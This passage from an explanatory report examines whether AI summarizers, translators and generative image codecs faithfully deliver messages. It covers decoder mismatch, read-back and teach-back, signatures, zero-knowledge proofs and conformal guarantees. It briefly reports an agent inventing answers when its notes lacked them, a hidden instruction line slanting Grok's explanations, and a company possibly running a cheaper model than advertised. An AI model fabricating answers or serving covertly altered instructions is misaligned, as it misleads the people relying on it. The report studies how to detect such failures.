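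*PICD* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with a generative decoder, which might otherwise turn an "a" into a clear "c". The text arrives without loss, but a diffusion model has to redraw it as part of the picture. In one comparison, the overlap between the text recognized before and after compression was 0.35 without the transmitted text and 0.46 with it and several other improvements, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. An app could avoid the redrawing by showing the transmitted characters beside the picture. But if the sender's device misread the sign, the receiver would get a wrong number in clear type.

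### When the receiver's device draws something else

All of this assumes that the receiver's decoder gives the same result as the sender's copy. Computers round the results of long calculations, and different graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order, so the last digits can differ.

A tiny difference between the calculations at the two ends can make a file unreadable, because entropy coding needs both to produce identical probability estimates. In *Towards Reproducible Learning-based Compression*, Pang, Lodhi and colleagues (2024) give an example in which an Nvidia H100 chip couldn't decode a file encoded on the older A100. Suppose the encoder calculates 0.4999999 and the decoder 0.5000001. These round to 0 and 1. They have the encoder flag every value this close to a rounding boundary, so that both sides settle on the same result. This made the files about 1% larger. *What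 Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) describes a codec that runs the sensitive calculation on the device's main processor, which follows stricter arithmetic rules.

The problem persists with newer hardware. Arunruangsirilert, Sun and Katto (2026), in *Streamable Neural Video Compression*, tested a neural video codec on 12 Nvidia chips from four generations. In the fastest mode, a high-definition video had a PSNR of 26.3 decibels on compatible chips but about 13 on chips from other generations, where the squared error was roughly 20 times as large. More precise arithmetic made the three newest generations compatible at that resolution but made the codec three to four times slower. At 4K, the chips still split into three incompatible groups.

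Failures this large are at least obvious to the viewer. When decoding worked, every chip produced exactly the same video from the same file, so a check by the sender would have been valid. Slight differences between results may not matter. *LatentStore* (2026), a paper on storing AI-generated pictures as latents, compares the same latents decoded on two types of chip. Of the colour values, 47% were identical, and most of the others differed by 1 to 3 levels out of 255, which is far too little to turn a 6 into an 8.

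Random sampling is a bigger obstacle, because two draws from the same file can show different digits. Two devices can produce the same random numbers if they start from the same seed (Yang and Mandt, 2026, *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression*). But *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (2026) warns that two machines with identical inputs and seeds can still produce different outputs, because small rounding differences grow from one layer of a network to the next.

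Some designs let the receiver choose the generator. In *Your Codec, Your Generator* (2026), the receiver picks the image model and the amount of starting noise, and the method forces the generated picture to agree with the received code. The sender therefore can't know which picture will appear. The receiver can't check the picture by encoding it again and comparing the codes, because a picture with a wrong digit can agree with the received code just as well as one with the right digit.

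### Previews, marked changes and protected words

Text doesn't need a decoder, so a preview shows the sender exactly what will be sent. The preview doesn't help if the receiver's phone then shortens the message, because Ana can't control Marek's summarizer, just as she can't control which image model he uses.

A list of changes is easier to check than a finished text. In Ana's message to the roofer, the list would show that the assistant had deleted "I'm not happy with the repair" and turned "I might have to ask someone else" into a firm plan. She overlooked both changes when she read the polished version. But if the assistant rewrites every sentence, the list will include nearly the whole message. A tool could list only the changes that affect meaning, but it would need a model to pick them out, and LLM judges often miss a dropped "perhaps". An assistant that edits as little as possible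 avoids much of this problem.

Software can also stop the model from changing names, numbers and quotations. It replaces each one with a placeholder, lets the model rewrite the text around them, and then restores the originals. A simple program can confirm that every placeholder is still there. The model then can't change £400 to £450, but it can still write that Ana owes the roofer £400 when he has only asked for it. Likewise, the 50,000 in the news story translated through Thai survived while the facts around it changed. Hiding a number can also cause grammatical errors in languages such as Polish, where the word for "tablets" takes a different form after 2 than after 5.

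### Asking the sender what they mean

These checks only compare the delivered version with what the sender wrote, so the only way to find out which leak Ana meant in her message to her brother is to ask her.

*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) proposes a system called LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"), in which one AI agent interviews the sender. A second turns the interview into structured notes, which the sender can review and correct. The receiver then puts questions to a third agent, which is supposed to answer only from the notes.

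The researchers used Anthropic's Claude to build a version for academic papers and tested it on five published computer science papers. Their method calls for an expert to play the author in the interview, so that the published paper can serve as the record of what the "author" meant. Human evaluators rated the notes 85% to 90% accurate on abstracts and main contributions, but 60% to 70% on detailed methods and statistics. As an example of lost detail, Rafi and colleagues describe a stated accuracy of 94.3% becoming "high accuracy", which protected numbers would prevent.

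When one interview was processed ten times, only seven sets of notes included a limitation that the author had mentioned. The third agent was also asked 50 questions. It answered 82% of the directly answerable ones accurately, but when the notes didn't contain the answer, it made one up 31% of the time.

These are preliminary results from a small test, and newer models may invent fewer answers. The test also leaves out the situation in which an interview would help most, when a sender like Ana hasn't noticed that a phrase such as "the leak" is ambiguous. Someone working from a finished paper already has clear answers. Rafi and colleagues recommend that senders confirm the notes before anyone else sees them, but they don't report how many errors senders would catch.

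### Repeating the words and stating the consequence

In air traffic control, the receiver has long confirmed the message. The pilot reads the controller's instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes. AVweb's *Misheard Mistakes* quotes the US rules, under which pilots should repeat the important numbers and controllers must make sure the read-back is correct. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to monitor read-backs. In one example, a controller told a pilot to turn to heading 330 and the pilot repeated "30". The language model caught the error, which another part of the system had missed.

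Estimates of how well controllers catch such errors vary widely. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) cites studies of airport towers from the 1990s in which pilots made errors in at most 1% of read-backs and controllers left 40% of those errors uncorrected. A later study of approach control found errors in 6% of read-backs, of which controllers left 92% uncorrected, perhaps because it counted errors differently. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites research in which controllers handling aircraft between airports caught up to 90% of errors.

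Deciding what counts as an error can be difficult. In one exchange at New York's JFK airport, the pilot left an instruction to turn right out of the read-back, and the controller didn't correct the omission, possibly because the route made the turn obvious. Few uncorrected errors cause harm. Chen and colleagues estimate that there is one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 163,000 uncorrected errors. None of these figures show how much safer read-back makes flying. Measuring that would require a comparison with flights that don't use it.

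According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, studies in the 1990s found that read-back errors rose as messages became more complex, and researchers advised controllers to send shorter ones. Sending instructions as text avoids mishearing, but Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (2017) that a controller can still send the wrong instruction and a pilot can still misread a correct one.

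Medicine has a similar practice called teach-back. A nurse asks the patient to repeat the instructions in their own words, and explains them again if the patient gets them wrong. Suppose a clinic writes to Ana, "Your scan is on Thursday at 2 pm. Don't eat for eight hours beforehand." Her phone shortens this to "Scan Thursday 2 pm. No food after 8."

If Ana rings the clinic and repeats those words, the receptionist hears the right day, the right time and a familiar "eight", and may well say yes. If she says, "So I'll have breakfast at seven," the receptionist can tell her that she has to stop eating at six. Mentioning breakfast also exposes the mistake if the phone passed on the clinic's exact words but Ana miscounted the hours. If her answer goes back through a translator, a new sentence about breakfast is less likely than the repeated phrase to reverse the original error and so hide it from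 the receptionist.

Saltzer and colleagues similarly distinguish a receipt showing that a message reached a computer from a program's acknowledgement that it has carried out the request. Ana's plan for breakfast is stronger evidence than the receipt but weaker than the acknowledgement, since she could still forget and eat at nine.

The evidence for teach-back is encouraging but inconclusive. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a review, reports that readmissions within 30 days fell from 27.0% to 10.2% in a heart failure programme and from 25.8% to 12.0% among bypass patients. In both cases teach-back was one of several measures, so its own effect is hard to separate. In another study in the review, patients who gave correct answers in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted (p = 0.775). That result doesn't settle whether teach-back works,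 because a patient who answers wrongly gets a second explanation and may leave just as well informed.

*Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* reviews randomized trials. The most consistent benefits were that parents and caregivers gave medicines more safely and knew more about them, which is close to what a message about tablets has to achieve. The trials differed too much to combine their results into one estimate.

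### Do people check, and is it worth their time?

Professionals with a duty to check, such as air traffic controllers and medical reviewers, still miss many errors. The medical reviewers missed about half or more of the omissions. Someone glancing at a notification has less training and less reason to look, so they will probably catch fewer errors.

Fluent writing makes this worse by removing a common reason for suspicion, as the pilot study of trust in machine translation suggested. Some checks, such as back-translation, can also reassure people without helping them.

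Checking also uses up the time that the intermediary was meant to save. Suppose a summary takes 10 seconds to read and the original takes 60. Opening every original after reading its summary takes 70 seconds per message, which is worse than having no summaries. Ana could open only some of them, and an automatic check could help her choose. The hypothetical check from earlier in the report flagged 194 of 1,000 summaries, including 42 of the 50 unfaithful ones. The table assumes that she spots every error once she has the original in front of her:

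| What Ana reads | Total time | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 summaries only | 2.8 hours | 0 |
| The summaries and 194 originals chosen at random | 6.0 hours | about 10 |
| The summaries and the 194 flagged originals | 6.0 hours | 42 |
| 1,000 originals only | 16.7 hours | 50 |

Most of the automatic check's flags are false alarms, but it still makes Ana's time more than four times as productive. Saltzer and colleagues give the same role to checks inside a network, which reduce the work at the ends without replacing it. If Ana notices only half the errors in the originals she opens, she catches 21 instead of 42.

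It often takes less time overall for the sender to check a message than for the receivers to check it. If a school sends a message to 300 parents, a teacher can check the final text in 30 seconds, while the parents would need five hours in total to each open and read a one-minute original. For a private message with a single reader, it makes more sense to check only doses, payments and appointments, where asking the reader what they are going to do takes a few seconds.

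## What can signatures, cryptographic proofs and statistics guarantee?

All the checks described so far can miss an error, but some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. These guarantees range from the strongest, that every bit arrives unchanged, to the weakest, a limit on how often errors happen on average. Each covers one precisely worded statement, which is usually much narrower than "Marek will understand what Ana meant".

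### Exact delivery

A digital signature shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it. The sender's software computes a hash, a short number (often 256 bits) that depends on every bit of the file, and combines it with a private key that only the sender has. The receiver's software uses the matching public key to check the signature against the file that arrived. Saltzer and colleagues' checksum catches accidental changes, but anyone who alters a file on purpose can recalculate the checksum to match. They can't produce the sender's signature for the altered file without the private key.

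This holds as long as the private key stays secret, the receiver has the right public key, and nobody can find two files with the same hash.

ITU added messages for signed video to H.266 in January 2026. It added the same messages to the older H.264 in June, according to *Advanced video coding for generic audiovisual services* (ITU, 2026). *Trustworthy Authentication Mechanism for Video Coding at an Elementary Stream Level* (Pfaff, Sühring and colleagues, 2025) describes the three messages. The first marks the start of the signed video and points to the sender's certificate, which contains the public key. The second sorts the pictures into groups that software can check separately, and the third carries the signature.

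The signature for each segment of video also covers the hash of the previous segment, so the check fails if somebody removes, inserts or reorders segments. A viewer who joins partway through must wait for the next segment before their software can verify the first one they received. If the audio format also supports signatures, an identifier shared by the video and soundtrack can show that the sender meant them to go together.

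These checks are very strict. In *Securing Video Pipelines*, Nieto (2026) presents open-source software for signing H.266 video and notes that re-encoding a video invalidates all its signatures. Messaging apps often re-encode videos to save data, so a receiver could see a warning about a video in which nothing important has changed.

Pictures can carry a signed record of their history in a format called C2PA, named after the industry coalition that developed it. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) explains that the record contains "assertions", such as where the picture was taken, and that many manufacturers of high-end cameras add the record at capture. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the specifications make only two security claims: that software can detect tampering with the record, and that it can detect changes to the file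 outside an "exclusion range", a set of bits that the check ignores.

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature shows that the record hasn't changed and which key signed it. It doesn't show whether the record's assertions are true, so someone with a legitimate key can sign a misleading record. Attackers can also strip a record from a picture and attach a new one with different assertions.

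Recompressing a picture breaks the exact match between file and record. C2PA therefore also allows "soft bindings", which link the record to something that should survive recompression, such as a fingerprint of how the picture looks. But attackers can construct a different picture with the same fingerprint. Even without an attack, a fingerprint that survives recompression may also stay the same when an 8 in the picture turns into a 4. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) offers a stricter compromise, a signature that stays valid when somebody crops the picture but not when they scale or blur it.

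### Detail that the signature doesn't cover

A signature on a compressed file covers the bits the sender transmitted, not the detail that a generative decoder later adds on the receiver's device. Hofer and Böhme found that one photo showed 2254-7664 in place of 2264-7668 after decoding. If the sender had signed the compressed file, the signature would have been valid, because the file arrived intact and the error appeared only during decoding.

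Signing the original photo wouldn't help, since the decoded pixels never match it exactly. The sender's device could instead run the receiver's decoder, let the sender approve the result, and sign a hash of those pixels. If the receiver's pixels matched the signed hash, that would prove the receiver is looking at the approved picture. But both decoders would have to produce identical pixels, and they often don't when they run on different graphics chips.

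Face-reenactment calls have an additional gap, because a signature would not protect the face that the receiver's device draws from a portrait and the face's movements. The H.266 signing system would protect both the portrait and the movements if it is set to sign supplementary messages, including those that carry the movements. With that setting off, a valid signature might protect only the portrait.

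A signature could help Ana detect the swindler who calls with her brother's face. If her phone already had her brother's public key, it could check whether the call was signed with his private key. The swindler doesn't have that key, so the call would fail the check. It would pass, though, if the swindler had stolen her brother's unlocked phone.

### A maximum error for every pixel

Near-lossless compression allows small changes but limits the error in every pixel. JPEG-LS, a standard from the late 1990s, has a mode that does this. The encoder predicts each pixel value from neighbours it has already coded and calculates the difference r between the true value and the prediction. If δ is the largest permitted error, it sends

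q = round(r / (2δ + 1))

and the decoder adds q(2δ + 1) to the same prediction. Suppose δ is 2, the prediction is 100 and the true value is 113. Then r is 13, the encoder sends 13/5 rounded to 3, and the decoder shows 115, which is 2 too high. No value can be off by more than 2. Errors don't accumulate from pixel to pixel, because the encoder bases its predictions on the same slightly wrong values that the decoder has.

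This rules out a changed digit in ordinary print. Turning a black 6 on white paper into an 8 would change some pixels by 100 levels or more, and the limit is 2 levels per pixel.

The guarantee only covers differences in brightness larger than 2δ, so very faint details can be lost. If a hairline crack in one of Ana's roof tiles has a brightness of 100 and the tile around it 104, both could come out as 102, and the crack would disappear.

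Near-lossless compression also needs a lot of data. Merging five neighbouring levels into one saves at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per value. If lossless compression needs 4 bits per value, the near-lossless version still needs at least 1.7, far more than generative codecs use.

Text has no comparable limit because the size of a change doesn't indicate how much it matters. "The roofer is now coming" and "The roofer is not coming" differ by one letter.

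### Proof that a program ran correctly

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation produced a stated result without revealing its private inputs. Suppose a camera signs a photo of an accident, and the sender then crops it and blurs a child's face. The sender's software can prove that the published picture is a photo signed by that camera with only those two edits applied. The receiver can check this proof without seeing the child's face. If the cryptography is sound, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing the check.

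PhotoProof, ZK-IMG and VerITAS do this for edits to pictures. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, which presents croppable signatures as a competing method, describes ZK-IMG as slower than that method and VerITAS as needing substantial computing power and bandwidth. *Soft Redaction* applies the idea to C2PA records. Its prototype proves that a camera took a picture within a given distance of a public place without revealing the exact location.

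The same approach can cover a language model. One reason to want this, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), is that a company might quietly run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises. To rule this out, the proof has to link the model, the input and the computation. Such a proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce.

Producing proofs has become much more practical. In March 2026, *NanoZK* (2026) extrapolated from measurements on smaller networks that proving a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would take about two minutes with 12 parallel processes. By November, *Sable* (2026) had proved runs of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. For one input of about 4,000 tokens, a proof took 92 seconds, not counting a one-time setup of about 24 minutes. That is too slow for a live call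 but might be acceptable for a letter from a hospital. One ordinary processor core was enough to check the proof. *Sable* doesn't yet have a zero-knowledge mode, so its proofs aren't suitable when the source has to stay secret.

A correctly run model can still mistranslate. If Meta had attached a proof to its English version of Chief Minister Siddaramaiah's post, the proof would have confirmed that the stated model produced the false announcement of his death from the Kannada text.

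Proofs are more useful against hidden changes by the platform. If the proof covers the model's full instructions, users can confirm that nobody added a line like the one that slanted Grok's explanations. A platform could also prove that the source and the delivered version passed a particular faithfulness check. With a zero-knowledge proof, the receiver could verify this without seeing the source. But the proof would not make the check any better at catching unfaithful summaries.

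### A limit on the error rate

Conformal prediction limits how often a system makes errors by using examples that people have already checked. Suppose a clinic wants at most 10% of its AI summaries to contain a false claim. It collects 99 past messages with their summaries. Software splits each summary into claims and gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, and people mark the false claims. Each summary's own score is the highest confidence score of any false claim in it, or 0 if it has none. Deleting every claim that scores at or below this number would remove all the false claims from that summary.

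The clinic sorts the 99 summary scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its threshold. Its software then deletes every claim in a new summary whose confidence is at or below the threshold. If the new message is like another random draw from the same pool as the 99, its summary's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to theirs, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the threshold. After the deletions, at least 90% of new summaries should therefore contain no false claims.

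In general, with n checked documents and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The proof doesn't require the confidence scores to be any good. Random scores would also meet the target, but the software would have to delete many more true claims.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the clinic's summary of Ana's message claims that the clinic moved the scan (0.95), that the new day is Tuesday (0.70), and that the doctor is away (0.90). Only the second claim is false, and the software deletes it because its score is below 0.8. Ana reads, "The clinic moved the scan because the doctor is away." The summary now contains no false claims, but she still doesn't know when to come.

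*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced this method and tested it on answers from GPT-4. Mohri and Hashimoto used Google to check whether each claim was true, but the same mathematics works if people mark whether a source supports each claim. For short biographies, deleting about half the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 30% to 80%. For questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised that share by about 15 percentage points.

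The guarantee assumes that turning the remaining claims back into fluent text neither adds nor removes any. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 did this rewriting, so this step could itself add or remove claims, as any AI rewrite can.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 messages the clinic might have collected. The rate the clinic gets from one set will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto saw a typical variation of about 9 points with 25 answers for setting the threshold and 25 for testing it.

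### What the average can hide

Suppose 900 of a clinic's next 1,000 messages are about appointments and 100 are about doses. If every appointment summary were right, the clinic would meet its 90% target even if every dose summary were wrong. It could calibrate separately for dose messages, but it would need enough checked examples of them, and the same problem could recur within that group, for instance with children's doses.

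The guarantee also fails if new messages stop resembling the checked ones. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to claims written by smaller open models. The share of outputs without a false claim could fall below the target, most noticeably for maths problems. A clinic that switches to a new summarizer may therefore have to recalibrate, even if its patients and messages stay the same.

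A statistical guarantee can fail when only the circumstances change. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) kept the questions the same but put the models under pressure to conform. With a 10% error target, coverage fell far below 90% for three of four models, even though each model had its own calibration. Calibrating under the same pressure restored coverage to 90.0%.

People or models have to label the errors in the calibration examples, and the guarantee holds only for errors as they define them. *CARE*, the system that flags omissions and unsupported statements in medical summaries, uses labels from GPT-5. It is designed to leave no more than 15% of a document's omissions unflagged on average. On a set of doctor–patient conversations, it left 3.3% unflagged according to GPT-5's labels, 6.7% according to one clinician's, and 21.0% according to another's, which is above the 15%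 target. These figures come from only 15 documents, but they fit the earlier finding that clinicians often disagree about what a summary should include.

Label errors do the most harm when the scoring model makes the same mistakes. *CARE* uses GPT-5-mini to score new summaries, and it may overlook the same errors that GPT-5 failed to label. When the researchers added label errors that matched the scoring model's mistakes, the share of hospital discharge summaries with an unsupported statement that wasn't flagged rose to 27%, above the 15% target.

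### The price of meeting the target

If a summarizer makes more errors than the target allows, no statistical method can meet the target without withholding something. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum. If a share μ of outputs is wrong and the target for the delivered ones is α, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs. For example, 31.3% of the AI scribes' notes in Fox and colleagues' study had an error. Getting this down to 10% would mean withholding at least 23.7% of the notes, or 237 in 1,000. Even that assumes a perfect detector that withholds only bad notes. A real one would also hold back good notes, so the share would be higher.

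Deleting claims can hide this problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. At high targets, the method often deleted so much that the answers became useless, so the researchers also report how many answers are not empty and how many contain enough to answer the question.

A guarantee against omissions has the opposite drawback, because the system has to keep too much. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that scores each sentence of a text for importance and keeps those above a calibrated threshold. In the test below, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the sentences, and the method guaranteed that at least 80% of summaries would keep at least 80% of the important ones.

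| Texts | Important sentences | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Company earnings calls | 10% | 63% |
| Customer-service conversations | 27% | 51% |
| News stories | 10% | 74% |
| Parts of scientific papers | 6% | 59% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 81% | 86% |

A summary that keeps three quarters of a news story saves little reading. Better importance scores would allow shorter summaries, so this problem may ease as models improve. Kuwahara and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the selected sentences more concisely. This kept more of the important content than asking the model for a summary directly, but the guarantee no longer applied.

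*CARE* flags passages for a clinician to check without changing the summary. To meet its omission target on long documents, it had to flag 62% to 72% of the source's sentences. The target limits only the average share of omissions missed, so at least one omission still went unflagged in 56% to 94% of those documents. Unsupported statements were much easier to handle. At a 15% target, *CARE* flagged 8% to 24% of the summary sentences, and between 5.7% and 12.8% of documents still had an unsupported statement that it hadn't flagged.

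The flags did help reviewers. In a trial with three clinicians and 75 reviews, the clinicians and *CARE* together found 79.0% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% for clinicians working alone. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

### Marking the parts of a picture to trust

Conformal methods can mark which areas of a picture to trust. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) does this for a model that enlarges small pictures and invents the missing detail. The method generates several versions of each picture and measures how much they differ at every point. It then uses pictures whose originals are available to set how much the versions may differ in the trusted area.

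The guarantee depends on how errors are measured. In one version, people mark where an enlarged picture differs from the original. With the error level set at 0.187, on average no more than 18.7% of pictures should have any such difference inside the trusted area. In the published examples, the method marked large parts of the pictures as untrustworthy, and those parts were wrong.

In the other version, software compares colours after blurring both pictures. This leaves more of the picture trusted, but the blur could largely hide a small changed digit, in which case the trusted area would contain a wrong phone number and still meet its guarantee.

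The guarantee also weakens if some of the calibration pictures were in the training data, because the model may reproduce those unusually well. If 20 of 100 were, the proven error limit rises by about a quarter. *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (2026) proposes similar masks for pictures from cameras inside the body, where an invented detail could mislead a surgeon.

### Why a shorter version has to merge messages

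A delivered version of k bits can take at most 2ᵏ forms. If more than 2ᵏ sources are possible, at least two of them must produce the same delivered version. No decoder or reader, however good, can then tell from that version alone which of those sources the sender wrote.

If N sources are equally likely, the chance of recovering the right one is at most

2ᵏ / N

For an eight-digit phone number in one of Zhang and colleagues' 16-bit pictures, this is 2¹⁶ / 10⁸, or less than 0.07%. Training a better model wouldn't change this. (Hashes have the same limit. Many files share each 256-bit hash, and signatures are secure only because nobody knows how to find two of them.)

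What the receiver already knows can reduce N. If Ana's brother knows that the roofer comes on either Thursday or Friday, one bit is enough to tell him which. Lossless compression similarly gives likely messages short codes and unlikely ones longer codes.

For text, the practical limit is much tighter than the formula suggests. A 60-character code could distinguish an enormous number of source messages, but Ana has to be able to read the notification, and 60 characters of ordinary words have room for perhaps two or three facts. Clinic messages that agree on those facts may all produce the same notification, even if one of them also tells her to stop taking her tablets.

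### Naming what has to survive

Because summaries are shorter than their sources, some different messages will end up with the same summary. A useful guarantee therefore has to list the differences that will be preserved. For a clinic, the guarantee might be that if two messages differ in the day, the time or whether the patient may eat beforehand, their summaries differ in the same way. The summarizer could then change or drop everything else without breaking the guarantee.

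Protecting a short list of facts takes very little data. Seven days, 96 quarter-hours and a choice of two rules about eating give 1,344 combinations, which fit into 11 bits. Adding one name from a list of 500 contacts brings this to 20 bits. An app could send these facts as separate fields, sign them, and show them unchanged beside the summary.

The app first has to identify them correctly. A simple program can find most numbers, but it can't reliably tell what a "not" applies to. In Ana's message about the roofer, "don't" applies to paying him, and only until the leak has stopped. The list would also have to include who wants what from whom, or the £400 could still be misreported as a debt.

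Guarantees are easier to give when the meaning has an exact definition. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates written instructions into a formal logic, where a formula is either correct or not, so it can guarantee a success rate chosen in advance. When more than one candidate formula remains, it relies on outside help to choose between them instead of deleting the doubtful part.

Private messages have no such definition, so someone has to draw up the list and will probably leave something out. A guarantee that covered only numbers, names and negations would still hold if the intermediary changed Ana's "might" to "will".
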